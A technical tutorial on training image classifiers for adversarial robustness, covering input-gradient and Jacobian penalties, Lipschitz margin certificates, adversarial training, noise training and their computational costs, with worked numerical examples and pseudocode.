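# Penalising input sensitivity when training deep networks: robustness gained and expressivity lost

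## Sensitivity, robustness and expressivity: the quantities involved

A neural network that classifies images turns a list of pixel values into one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. Engineers train it by adjusting its weights until a loss, a number that is large when the correct class scores badly, becomes small on the training examples. This procedure doesn't control how far the scores move when the input changes slightly. Engineers can control this by adding a measure of the network's sensitivity to the loss, or by restricting how much each layer may amplify a change. Either method can make predictions more stable, but it can also stop the network from fitting functions that the task needs.

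The usual reason for wanting this control is the adversarial example, an input that differs imperceptibly from an ordinary one but that the network misclassifies. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, described such inputs for deep image classifiers and looked for a cause in the layers. Each layer can stretch the difference between two inputs, and the next layer can stretch it further. They computed an upper bound on the stretch for each layer of AlexNet, an image classifier with eight layers of weights, and found values from 2.75 to 11. Eight layers at the lowest of those values could together multiply a change by more than 3,000. They noted that small enough bounds rule out adversarial examples, though large bounds do not prove that they exist, and suggested penalising the bounds during training.

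The size of a perturbation depends on the norm used to measure it. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any coordinate, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. A shift of 0.03 in each of the 3,072 colour values of a 32-by-32 image has an ℓ∞ norm of 0.03 and an ℓ2 norm of about 1.66, so attack sizes in different norms are not directly comparable.

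### Slope at one input and slope everywhere

The input gradient is the derivative of the training loss with respect to the input, taken at one example. Each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as one input coordinate increases. The input-output Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of every output score (logit) with respect to every input coordinate. For the usual cross-entropy loss, the chain rule gives the input gradient as the transposed Jacobian times p − e, where p holds the predicted class probabilities and e has a 1 at the correct class and 0 elsewhere. A small input gradient can therefore come from a small Jacobian or from a confident and correct prediction, which brings p − e close to zero.

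Derivatives describe sensitivity to infinitesimal input changes, while the Lipschitz constant covers finite ones. It is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs; the local Lipschitz constant considers only pairs within some neighbourhood. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* that, on a convex domain, the Euclidean Lipschitz constant of a differentiable function with one output equals the supremum of its gradient norm over the domain. Some networks have no finite global constant. Luo and colleagues give the example of dot-product self-attention, the central operation of transformer models, which amplifies input changes more as the input grows, so its Lipschitz constant is finite only on a bounded region.

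The Lipschitz constant is much easier to compute for a single linear layer, where it equals the spectral norm of the weight matrix. This norm is the matrix's largest singular value, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector's Euclidean length. The matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 0.5) triples a step along the first axis and halves a step along the second, so its spectral norm is 3. The ReLU activation function, which replaces negative values with zero, has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives the product bound, an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. This bound is often loose because consecutive layers need not stretch the same direction most. According to the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), global bounds can grow exponentially with depth while the gradients near a given input stay far smaller,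 and a bound that holds near the input is enough to exclude adversarial examples there.

### How much a small perturbation can raise the loss

Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and suppose an attacker may add any perturbation δ of size at most ε. For small δ, the loss changes by about g·δ, the sum of each gradient entry times the change in its coordinate. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker can change every coordinate independently by up to ε, so the best attack changes each one by ε, with the same sign as its gradient entry. Each term is then ε times the absolute value of a gradient entry, and the loss rises by about ε‖g‖₁. Under an ℓ2 budget, the best perturbation has length ε and points along g, which raises the loss by about ε‖g‖₂.

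*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) states that, to first order, an attack of size ε in the ℓp norm raises the loss by ε‖g‖q, where g is the input gradient and ℓq is the dual norm of ℓp, with 1/p + 1/q = 1. The relevant quantity for defending against ℓ∞ attacks is therefore the ℓ1 norm of g.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned the sign step into an attack, the fast gradient sign method, which needs only one gradient computation. They attributed its success to the large number of input dimensions. A linear score with n weights of average magnitude m shifts by εmn under the sign step. With 3,072 inputs and an average weight of 0.02, a change of 0.01 per input moves the score by about 0.61. Training on random noise of the same size helps very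 little, because the noise's positive and negative terms mostly cancel. On the MNIST images of handwritten digits, a network they trained with random changes of ±ε to every pixel still misclassified 86.2% of sign-step examples, against 89.4% for a network trained without the noise. Adversarial training, which means training on inputs perturbed to raise the loss as much as possible within a fixed size, reduced this error to 17.9%.

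Logistic regression with two inputs is small enough to check by hand. This example has weights w = (2, −1), no bias, the input x = (0.5, 0.5) and the label +1.

- The score is w·x = 0.5 and the loss is log(1 + e^(−0.5)) = 0.474.
- The derivative of the loss with respect to the score is −1/(1 + e^0.5) = −0.378, so the input gradient is −0.378 × (2, −1) = (−0.755, 0.378). Its ℓ1 norm is 1.133.
- For ε = 0.1 in the ℓ∞ norm, the predicted rise in the loss is 0.1 × 1.133 = 0.113.
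- The sign step is (−0.1, +0.1). It lowers the score to 0.2, and the loss becomes log(1 + e^(−0.2)) = 0.598, a true rise of 0.124.

Goodfellow and colleagues note that the sign step is exactly the worst perturbation for logistic regression, so the prediction falls 0.011 short only because of curvature, as the loss gets steeper when the score falls. Halving ε to 0.05 shrinks the gap to 0.0027, about a quarter of its former size, as expected for an error of order ε². *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2024) gives the same order for any twice-differentiable loss. An ℓ2 attack of size 0.1 does less damage here, raising the loss by a predicted 0.084 and an actual 0.090.

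The same model also shows that a small input gradient is, on its own, weak evidence of robustness. Multiplying both weights by 10 leaves the decision boundary unchanged, so flipping the prediction still takes a change of about 0.167 in each input. But the score at x is now 5, the prediction is confident, and the ℓ1 norm of the input gradient falls from 1.133 to 0.201. For ε = 0.1, the predicted rise is then 0.020, while the true rise is 0.120. In the worst case the result is gradient masking, where a network's gradients become useless to an attacker although nearby inputs still fool it.

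Deep networks add nonlinearity of their own, since a ReLU network is linear only within regions of the input space. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues concede that higher-order terms may dominate for perturbations of finite size, but in their experiments the first-order term dominated and its predictions closely matched the measured damage. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019), however, found that an ordinary input and its sign-step counterpart lay in different linear regions, and that the networks were markedly less linear along the sign step than along random directions. These findings are compatible if the slopes of neighbouring regions differ little, but the first-order figure is still an estimate and cannot serve as a guarantee.

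### From a Lipschitz constant to a guaranteed radius

A guarantee needs a bound on the slope over a whole region and one further quantity, the margin: the score of the predicted class minus the score of the runner-up. Let F(x) be the vector of scores, let L be an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant in the ℓ2 norm, and let M be the margin at x. Then no perturbation shorter than

M / (√2 · L)

in ℓ2 length can change the prediction. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, prove this in a few lines, and the argument runs as follows.

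Let u = F(x + δ) − F(x) be the change in the scores. The length of u is at most L‖δ‖₂ by the definition of L. Let a be the predicted class and b any other class. The lead of a over b changes by u_a − u_b, so it shrinks by at most |u_a| + |u_b|. Since u_a² + u_b² ≤ ‖u‖₂², this sum is at most √2‖u‖₂, and therefore at most √2·L‖δ‖₂. The lead was at least M before the change, so it stays positive over every other class if ‖δ‖₂ < M/(√2·L), and a remains the prediction.

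If the top two scores are 3.0 and 1.6 and L = 2, the margin is 1.4 and the radius is 1.4/(2√2) = 0.495. An input change of that size can move the score vector by a distance of at most 0.99. The most damaging move of that length lowers the top score by 0.7 and raises the second by 0.7, which makes both 2.3.

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the version for other norms, which replaces √2 with 2^(1/q). For ℓ∞ attacks the factor is 2, and L must also be a bound in the ℓ∞ norm. They also show that the margin is a poor guide to robustness without L. Around one photograph from the CIFAR-10 dataset, the margin of an ordinary 56-layer residual network fell from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with a known, small Lipschitz constant had a certified radius of about 0.24 around the same image. The certified radius depends only on the ratio of M to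 L, so dividing all scores by ten leaves it unchanged because both M and L are divided by ten.

The proof also works with a local constant, provided that the neighbourhood contains the whole ball. The looser the bound on the constant, the smaller the certified radius. Tsuzuku and colleagues compared these quantities on a small convolutional network trained without regularisation. Their computed upper bound was about 40 times their estimate of the true global constant, and replacing the global constant with a local one gained only a further factor of 1.13. The median certified radius on the test images was 0.012, while the median perturbation that an actual attack needed was 0.97. When they trained the same network with the bound in the loss, the factor of 40 fell to 1.42 and the median certified radius rose to 1.02.

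### Three accuracies, and what a network can represent

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack of a stated size. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and for which a proof rules out any change of prediction under perturbations up to a stated size. Suppose a network gets 920 of 1,000 test images right, an attack of size 0.5 leaves 540 of them right, and the margin certificate covers 410 at the same size and in the same norm. The share that stays correct under every perturbation up to that size then lies between 41% and 54%. A stronger attack may lower the upper figure, and a tighter Lipschitz bound may raise the lower one. Brau and colleagues reserve the term robust accuracy for this share, which usually nobody can compute, so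 a reader comparing results has to check which definition applies. They add that a certificate only proves that a prediction is stable, so a network that is confidently wrong at x may be provably wrong throughout a neighbourhood of x.

Expressivity is the set of functions that a network of a given design can represent or approximate. Goodfellow and colleagues observed that a linear classifier cannot stay constant around each training point and still give different points different outputs, but that a network with one sufficiently wide hidden layer can approximate a function that does both, though training may not find it. Restricting the weights can reduce expressivity. For example, a ReLU network whose layers each have norm at most 1 cannot reproduce the absolute value function, even though that function never amplifies a change in its input. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense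 against adversarial examples* (2018) uses this function as its first example.

### Penalties and limits

A gradient penalty is a term added to the training loss that grows with the size of the input gradient or of the Jacobian. Training minimises the ordinary loss plus λ times the penalty, with the weight λ chosen by the engineer. Sensitivity stays high wherever reducing it would raise the ordinary loss by more than it would lower the weighted penalty, so choosing λ does not fix the final sensitivity in advance. The penalty also acts only at the points where training evaluates it. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found a striking discrepancy between gradient norms on training images and on test images, so a low norm on training images does not guarantee a low norm on test images.

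A limit excludes sensitive networks from the search. For example, an engineer can divide each weight matrix by its spectral norm before using it, so that its norm is always 1. If every activation function has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, the network is then 1-Lipschitz, meaning that its output never changes by more than its input does. This is a layer-by-layer limit, which caps each layer's norm separately rather than capping or penalising the product of the norms.

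Penalties can also target the weights. Brau and colleagues describe one that pulls each weight matrix towards the matrices that preserve length. Because training must also reduce the classification loss, the weights approach that set but are not guaranteed to reach it. After training with a penalty, one can still compute an upper bound on L and issue certificates from it, but the bound may be too large for the certificates to be useful. With a limit, L is known before training starts, but the margin is not. A 1-Lipschitz network with a margin of 0.01 has a certified radius of only 0.007.

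## Choosing which sensitivity to penalise

An engineer who adds a gradient penalty has to decide whether to differentiate the loss or the scores, which norm to take, and how to combine the values from different training examples. Each combination of choices controls the response to a particular kind of input change. Some of the resulting penalties can shrink without making the network any harder to fool. In the formulas below, ℓ is the training loss at an input x, g is the input gradient, and J is the input-output Jacobian, with one row per class and one column per input coordinate. For each formula, training minimises its average over the examples.

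### Penalties on the loss gradient

The oldest candidate is the squared Euclidean length of the input gradient:

ℓ + λ‖g‖₂²

Drucker and LeCun introduced the penalty on the loss's input gradient in 1992 as double backpropagation, for networks with a quadratic loss. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, restated it for cross-entropy and studied it as a defence. They wanted small input changes to barely affect the divergence between the predicted probabilities and the label. The penalty matches ℓ2 attacks because it uses the ℓ2 norm.

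For ℓ∞ attacks the matching objective is

ℓ + λ‖g‖₁

The ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms of a gradient can differ widely. With 3,072 inputs, a gradient whose ℓ2 norm is 1 has an ℓ1 norm of 1 if only one coordinate is nonzero, and about 55 if all coordinates have equal magnitude. The ℓ2 penalty is the same in both cases, but an ℓ∞ attack does about 55 times as much damage in the second.

*Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust* (Finlay, Calder and colleagues, 2018) connects the unsquared norms to adversarial training. A one-step attack of size ε raises the loss by about ε times the dual norm of g, so training on attacked examples is, to first order, the same as adding a gradient penalty with λ = ε. With the ℓ1 norm, for example, λ = 0.03 corresponds to a sign step of 0.03 per pixel. If training averages the clean and attacked losses, the equivalent λ is ε/2. The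 squared penalty does not correspond to a fixed attack size, because its effect depends on the gradient's current size.

Finlay and colleagues also vary how the examples combine. Their full objective is

average loss + ε · (average gradient norm) + λ · (Lipschitz constant)

In practice they replace the Lipschitz constant with the largest loss-gradient norm in the current batch of training examples. Suppose a batch has four examples with gradient norms of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 2. A small reduction in any one of these norms lowers their average by the same amount. The mean of the squares falls twenty times as much if the reduction is in the norm of 2 rather than in one of the others. The maximum falls only if the norm of 2 does, so penalising it targets only the most sensitive example.

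Finlay and colleagues need only the Lipschitz term to prove that their regularised model generalises to new data, while the average term corresponds to one-step adversarial training. They also warn that the largest gradient norm on the training data can grossly underestimate the Lipschitz constant.

### Penalties on the Jacobian

A penalty on J covers the response of every score, whatever the label. The simplest version uses the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries:

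ℓ + λ‖J‖_F²

Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida used this norm in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019) to defend against random and adversarial perturbations, and chose λ based on clean performance and robustness to white noise. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018) credits earlier explicit penalties of the same kind to Rifai and colleagues (2011) and Sokolić and colleagues (2017).

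The Frobenius norm measures how strongly the scores respond to a small input change, on average over all directions. If each input coordinate receives independent noise with mean zero and variance s², the score vector moves by J times the noise, to first order, and the average squared length of that movement is s²‖J‖_F². An attacker, however, looks for the single direction with the strongest response.

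For ℓ2 attacks that strongest response is the spectral norm of J, written σ(J). Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, penalise it at each training example:

ℓ + (λ/2)·σ(J)²

This differs from penalising the spectral norm of each weight matrix, because J depends on x and so the penalty acts where the data lie. Roth and colleagues expect the Frobenius norm to work less well against iterative ℓ2 attacks, since it is only an upper bound on the spectral norm. (They describe it as the sum of all singular values. It is in fact the square root of the sum of their squares, but it is still an upper bound, and their argument needs no more than that.)

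The gap between the two norms depends on the network. *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (Tsyganov, Frolov and colleagues, 2025) reports a ratio ‖J‖_F²/σ(J)² of about 32 for a wide residual network trained without a penalty on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes. The direction that an ℓ2 attacker would use therefore contributed only about 1/32 of the squared Frobenius norm.

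The spectral norm belongs to a family of operator norms. The (p, q) norm of J is the largest ℓq change in the scores that an input change of ℓp size 1 can cause in the linearised network. Roth and colleagues list how to compute the common cases:

| Norm limiting the input change | Norm measuring the change in scores | Value for J |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | ℓ2 | largest singular value |
| ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | largest ℓ2 norm of a row |
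| ℓ∞ | ℓ∞ | largest ℓ1 norm of a row |
| ℓ1 | ℓ2 | largest ℓ2 norm of a column |
| ℓ∞ | ℓ2 or ℓ1 | NP-hard to compute |

Each row holds the derivatives of one class's score, so the third case gives the most that an ℓ∞ attack of size 1 can change any single score. The last case is NP-hard, meaning that no known efficient algorithm works for every matrix, so training has to use an approximation.

Tsyganov and colleagues penalise what they call the two-to-infinity norm. They write the Jacobian with inputs as rows, so in the layout used here their norm is the largest ℓ2 norm of a column, the ℓ1-to-ℓ2 case in the table. It measures the greatest effect that any one pixel has on the score vector, and the matching attack limits the sum of absolute changes to the input, its ℓ1 norm. They chose it because image classifiers have far more inputs than classes, and the Frobenius and spectral norms can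 grow with the number of inputs, whereas the largest column norm need not. They report better robustness than with Frobenius or spectral penalties, but their attacks took at most two steps, and one of them, the sign step, limits the ℓ∞ norm instead of the matching ℓ1 norm.

### Penalising the range of outputs around an input

All the penalties so far look at slopes at single points. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Robust Deep Neural Networks*, penalise the effect of perturbations of finite size. They consider every input within ℓ∞ distance ε of x and bound the lowest and highest value that each score can take. These ranges form a box in the space of scores, and the penalty is its volume:

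ℓ + λ · ∏ᵢ (highest score i − lowest score i)

Finding the exact extremes can take hours for one network. For training, Wang and colleagues replace each ReLU with a set of linear constraints, which gives a box that contains all reachable scores but may be larger than necessary.

They compared this penalty with a Frobenius penalty on MNIST. The Frobenius penalty produced the smaller Jacobian, at 2.75 on their measure against 7.75 for the box penalty. But their linear relaxation could not rule out a successful attack on 71.7% of test images for the Frobenius-trained network, against 12.6% for the box-trained one and 96.6% for a network with neither penalty. So a network can have steeper slopes at the test images and still allow a stronger guarantee around them. The comparison is biased towards the box penalty, because the test used the same kind of relaxation that the box-trained network had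 been trained to satisfy. Each method also had only one training run.

Volume is an awkward summary of sensitivity because it is a product, so one short side can make it small. If one side of a ten-dimensional box shrinks from 1 to 0.001 while the others stay at 1, the volume falls by a factor of a thousand, but nine of the ten scores vary just as much as before. Volumes are also hard to interpret because changes in the ten sides multiply. In the MNIST comparison, the volume fell from 4.6 × 10¹² without a penalty to 5.5 × 10³ with the box penalty, which is equivalent to shortening each side by a factor of about 7.8.

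### Adversarial training as a Jacobian penalty

One-step adversarial training corresponds to an input-gradient penalty. Roth and colleagues prove a related result for training with iterative attacks. Let f(x) be the score vector, and suppose the adversarial term in the objective is the largest distance by which an attack can move it:

ℓ + λ · max over ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε of ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖_q

If the whole ball of radius ε around x lies inside one of the regions where a ReLU network is linear, then f(x + δ) − f(x) = Jδ, where J is the Jacobian at x. The maximum size of this change over the ball is ε times the (p, q) norm of J, so the adversarial term is a Jacobian penalty with weight λε.

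Roth and colleagues also prove that projected gradient ascent and the power method perform the same updates as the step size of the ascent goes to infinity. Projected gradient ascent, the usual iterative attack, takes repeated gradient steps and returns to the allowed ball whenever a step leaves it. The power method finds the top singular vector of the matrix J by repeatedly multiplying a vector by J and then by its transpose, rescaling each time. For the NP-hard norms, neither algorithm is certain to find the true maximum, but what they compute is still equivalent.

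The theorem has these conditions:

- The ball of perturbations lies inside a single linear region.
- The attack maximises the ℓq distance between the clean and the perturbed scores.
- Both p and q are 1, 2 or ∞.
- The step size of the attack tends to infinity.

Ordinary adversarial training does not meet all of these conditions. Its perturbations usually cross region boundaries, its attack maximises cross-entropy, and its steps are finite. Roth and colleagues tested how much the linearity condition matters on CIFAR-10. In networks trained with either adversarial training or the spectral penalty, the Jacobian remained a good approximation throughout the ball used in training. An ordinary network was much less linear, so the approximation is best in networks that one of the two methods has already smoothed. At matched clean accuracy, adversarially trained and spectrally penalised networks were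 about equally robust to 10-step attacks.

With cross-entropy, the attack instead pushes the scores in the direction p − e, as in the input gradient, which need not be close to the direction in which the scores respond most. Roth and colleagues conclude that input-gradient penalties and one-step adversarial training do not protect sufficiently against iterative attacks.

In a small example of this gap, a classifier with two inputs and linear scores gives the correct class a probability of 0.60, the second class 0.39 and the third 0.01. Raising the first input by 1 lowers the correct class's score by 1 and raises the second's by 1. Raising the second input by 1 raises the third class's score by 30.

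The input gradient is (0.79, 0.30), so it points mostly along the first input. A step along the gradient changes the prediction after an ℓ2 distance of 0.230, when the second class overtakes the correct one. A step along the second input alone changes it to the third class after only 0.136. The third class is closer, but it contributes little to the input gradient because its probability is 0.01. The spectral norm of J is 30, attained along the second input.

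### Input noise as a squared-Jacobian penalty

Adding noise to the training inputs is an even older way of making a network smoother. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed when this amounts to penalising derivatives. He considered a network trained on a sum-of-squares error E, half the squared distance between the outputs and the targets, averaged over the data. Each input coordinate received independent noise with mean zero and a small variance η².

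Bishop expands the outputs in a Taylor series and averages over the noise. The terms with a single factor of noise vanish because positive and negative values cancel. Two terms of order η² remain. One is half the sum of the squared derivatives of the outputs, and the other is the output error multiplied by the outputs' second derivatives. The second term could be negative without limit, which would make the expression useless as a training objective.

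Bishop then observes that the term disappears at the minimum. The best possible output for an input is the average of the targets that occur with it, and adding noise shifts this optimum only by an amount of order η². The errors therefore average out, and to order η² training with noise has the same minimum as training without noise on

E + (η²/2) · average of ‖J‖_F²

where J holds the derivatives of the network's outputs. The result assumes a large dataset and a network flexible enough to reach that average, as well as weak noise.

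Classification with cross-entropy leads to a different penalty. When each output is the probability y of a yes-or-no label, Bishop obtains the squared derivatives of y divided by y(1 − y). If y comes from a score through the logistic function, this equals the squared derivatives of the score multiplied by y(1 − y). That factor is 0.25 at y = 0.5 and about 0.01 at y = 0.99, so training with weak noise penalises the slope of the score only lightly where the network is confident.

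The equivalence helps explain why training on noise is a weak defence against attacks. The CIFAR-100 network has 3,072 inputs and a ratio ‖J‖_F²/σ(J)² of about 32. Random noise with a typical length of ε has variance ε²/3,072 per coordinate, so it moves the scores by an average squared distance of ε²‖J‖_F²/3,072, or about ε²σ(J)²/96. An ℓ2 attack of length ε can move them by a squared distance of ε²σ(J)². To first order, the attack therefore moves the scores about ten times as far as noise of the same length.

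Adding noise to the inputs is equivalent to a Frobenius penalty only while the noise is small, and a heavier penalty requires noise with a larger variance. An explicit Frobenius penalty avoids this limit because the engineer can raise λ without changing the inputs.

### When a smaller gradient leaves the decision unchanged

The loss gradient and the Jacobian can move in opposite directions. The logistic example with w = (2, −1) and x = (0.5, 0.5) shows this when its weights grow or shrink tenfold:

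| Weights | Score | Loss | ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient | ℓ1 norm of the score's gradient | ℓ∞ distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w/10 | 0.05 | 0.668 | 0.146 | 0.3 | 0.167 |
| w | 0.5 | 0.474 | 1.133 | 3 | 0.167 |
| 10w | 5 | 0.007 | 0.201 | 30 | 0.167 |

Scaling the weights from w to 10w leaves the predicted class unchanged for every input, but it shrinks the loss gradient and makes the Jacobian, the gradient of the score, ten times larger. The model therefore appears to have improved if we measure sensitivity by the loss gradient, but to have become much worse if we use the Jacobian.

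A real defence, defensive distillation, produced the same illusion in tests by Ross and Doshi-Velez. It trains a network on the predicted probabilities of an earlier network and divides all scores by a constant, 50 in their case, during training only, so the scores are 50 times larger at test time. On MNIST and on notMNIST, a dataset of letter images, the loss gradients became so small that the computer usually rounded them to zero. The sign-step attack then left the images unchanged, and the network appeared robust. But images perturbed to fool other networks fooled it too. A targeted attack, which lowers the loss for a chosen wrong class, also worked, because the difference between the predicted probabilities and a wrong label is large when the network is confident in the right one.

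Ross and Doshi-Velez also tried penalising the gradient of a different loss, the cross-entropy between the predictions and a uniform distribution over the classes. For K classes, this gradient is the transposed Jacobian times p − 1/K. The factor p − 1/K doesn't approach zero as the prediction becomes confident, so this penalty should be harder to reduce by inflating the scores. But in their comparison, ordinary double backpropagation gave the best robustness.

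A Jacobian penalty has the opposite weakness, because it rewards small scores. Dividing w by 10 lowers the ℓ1 norm of the score's gradient from 3 to 0.3 without moving the boundary. This raises the cross-entropy loss from 0.474 to 0.668, but a strong penalty can outweigh the increase. With λ = 0.1 and the squared ℓ2 length of the weights as the penalty, the same change lowers the objective from 0.974 to 0.673. Rescaling affects the box volume even more, because dividing ten scores by ten reduces it by a factor of ten billion.

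The remedy is to compare the sensitivity with the margin. In the table, score divided by score gradient is 0.05/0.3, 0.5/3 and 5/30, which are all 0.167. With several classes, let a be the predicted class and b a rival, and write Jₐ and J_b for their rows of the Jacobian. The distance at which b overtakes a is, to first order,

(score of a − score of b) / ‖Jₐ − J_b‖

with the norm dual to the attack's, and the smallest such value over all rivals estimates the distance to the decision boundary. Subtracting the rows also removes any change that raises all scores equally. Such a change makes J larger without affecting the prediction. The loss gradient is free of it already, because the entries of p − e sum to zero.

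Finlay and colleagues propose a similar estimate from the loss alone, (ℓ₀ − ℓ)/‖g‖, where ℓ₀ is the smallest loss at which the network misclassifies the input. For the logistic model, ℓ₀ is log 2. The estimate is 0.169 for w/10 and 0.193 for w, both close to the true 0.167. For 10w it is 3.42, about 20 times too large. The loss is nearly flat where the network is confident and steepens only closer to the boundary, so this estimate is most reliable for inputs the network is unsure about.

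### Matching the penalty to the aim

For resistance to ℓ∞ attacks, the natural starting point is to penalise the ℓ1 norm of the input gradient, with λ near the attack size. This penalty accounts for only one direction in the space of scores, so an engineer who expects iterative attacks has reason to prefer multi-step adversarial training or a penalty on the largest ℓ1 norm of a row of J. According to Roth and colleagues, their spectral penalty on the Jacobian requires about as much computation as multi-step adversarial training, so saving computation is not a reason to choose it.

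The spectral norm of J is the closest match for ℓ2 attacks. The Frobenius norm is a reasonable substitute when there are few classes, because with K classes it is at most √K times the spectral norm, or about 3.2 times for ten classes and 32 times for a thousand. The squared ℓ2 input gradient also fits this attack norm but, like its ℓ1 counterpart, is restricted to one direction.

The Frobenius norm is the right choice for weak random noise, where it directly measures the average response. If the noise expected in use is strong, training on samples of that noise captures its effect more accurately, because the derivative at x gives little information about how the network responds to inputs far from x.

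The quantity to bound for a guarantee is the local Lipschitz constant from ℓp to ℓq, which Luo and colleagues express as the supremum of the Jacobian's operator norm over a region. Penalties at individual points do not bound this constant, and neither does Finlay and colleagues' maximum term, which covers only a batch. Wang and colleagues' box does provide a guarantee. If the lowest possible score of the predicted class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class, no perturbation within the box's ε can change the prediction. The alternative is the margin certificate, with p chosen to match the norm used to limit the perturbation.

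## Computing the penalty and setting its strength

A gradient penalty contains a derivative, and training must differentiate the penalty again with respect to every weight. Automatic differentiation, the software that computes gradients for neural networks, can do this exactly, but in the timings below each training step took about 2.5 times as long as an ordinary one. Estimates can reduce this time, but each has its own error. The engineer must also choose the strength λ, and a value that suits the end of training can badly damage the network at the start.

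### One step of double backpropagation

An ordinary training step runs a batch of examples forward through the network to get the loss, then works backward to get the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight. Double backpropagation, Drucker and LeCun's method, differentiates with respect to the input in between. In pseudocode, with the squared ℓ2 norm as the penalty:

```
scores  = network(x)                        # forward pass
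losses  = cross_entropy(scores, y)          # one value per example
g       = gradient(sum(losses), x, keep_graph=True)
penalty = mean(squared_length(g))           # one length per example
total   = mean(losses) + lam * penalty
weights = weights - rate * gradient(total, weights)
```

The option `keep_graph` makes the software record how g depends on the weights. Without it, the program stores only the value of g, so the penalty looks plausible in the logs but has no effect on the weights. The third line differentiates the sum of the losses because using their mean would divide each example's gradient by the batch size. With 128 examples, this would make the squared penalty 16,384 times too small. The sum gives each example its own gradient only if the examples don't affect one another. With batch normalisation they do during training, because it rescales each example using statistics of the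 whole batch.

The logistic model with w = (2, −1), x = (0.5, 0.5) and label +1 is a single neuron, so one step can be computed by hand. Let s be the score, q = 1/(1 + e^s) the probability of the wrong label, and λ = 0.1.

- The forward pass and the gradient to the input give the values found earlier, a loss of 0.474 and g = −q·w = (−0.755, 0.378), with q = 0.378.
- The squared length of g is q²‖w‖₂² = 0.713. The weighted penalty is 0.071 and the objective is 0.545.
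- The weights affect the penalty directly through ‖w‖₂² and indirectly through q. The derivative of the penalty is therefore 2q²·w − 2q²(1 − q)‖w‖₂²·x = (0.5701, −0.2851) − (0.4436, 0.4436) = (0.1265, −0.7287).
- The derivative of the loss is −q·x = (−0.189, −0.189). Adding 0.1 times the penalty's derivative gives (−0.176, −0.262).
- With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights move to (2.018, −0.974) and the objective falls to 0.535.

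The term in w shrinks the weights. The term in x raises the score, which also shrinks the input gradient. Here the two terms nearly cancel for the first weight, so the penalty acts on this neuron partly by making it more confident.

### Passes and seconds

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, compared the cost of three kinds of training for a Swin Transformer, an image classifier based on attention, on the same eight V100 GPUs:

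| Training method | Network passes per batch | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty by double backpropagation | 5 | 1.85 |
| Adversarial training with a 3-step attack | 8 | 2.94 |

Adversarial training with three attack steps needs eight passes, because each attack step and the weight update all need one forward and one backward pass. Measured training time closely matched the pass count, with the penalty taking 63% as long as adversarial training. By the same count, one-step adversarial training needs only four passes, so the penalty saves time only when the attack has two or more steps.

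Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also started every run from a network already trained on ordinary images. This cut each run from 300 passes through the training set to 100, or from about three weeks to one. It shortened training more than replacing adversarial training with the penalty did.

### A finite difference along the gradient

Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, avoid the second differentiation. They compute the input gradient once, keep its direction d = g/‖g‖₂, and measure how much the loss rises over a short step of length h in that direction:

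‖g‖₂² ≈ ((ℓ(x + hd) − ℓ(x)) / h)²

They hold d constant, so ordinary backpropagation through the two losses gives the weight update. This introduces no error as h goes to zero, because ‖g‖₂ is the maximum of d·g over all unit vectors d, and a small change in d at the maximum has no first-order effect on d·g.

The remaining error comes from the curvature of the loss. For the neuron above, whose true squared norm is 0.713, h = 0.01 gives 0.723 and h = 0.1 gives 0.817, errors of 1.4% and 15%. Finlay and Oberman bound the error of the quotient, before squaring, by ω(h)/h, where ω(h) is the largest error of the first-order approximation over perturbations up to length h. For a smooth loss, ω(h) is of order h², so the quotient's error shrinks in proportion to h. But h cannot be too small, because the two losses must differ by more than the rounding error. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format,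 neighbouring values near 0.47 are about 0.002 apart. For the neuron with h = 0.01, the losses differ by only 0.0085, so the subtraction needs higher precision.

Finlay and Oberman used h = 0.01 and considered the error partly useful. The quotient measures the actual rise in the loss over the distance h, so minimising it also discourages curvature. It can also reflect a steeper linear region of a ReLU network that begins within that distance, which the derivative at x misses.

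For ℓ∞ attacks, they replace the direction with sign(g)/√N, where N is the number of inputs. The quotient then approximates ‖g‖₁/√N, so the penalty is approximately the squared ℓ1 norm divided by N. CIFAR-10 has 3,072 inputs, so their λ = 1 is equivalent to a weight of about 0.0003 on ‖g‖₁². Using λ = 1 with the exact squared norm would make the penalty about 3,000 times too strong.

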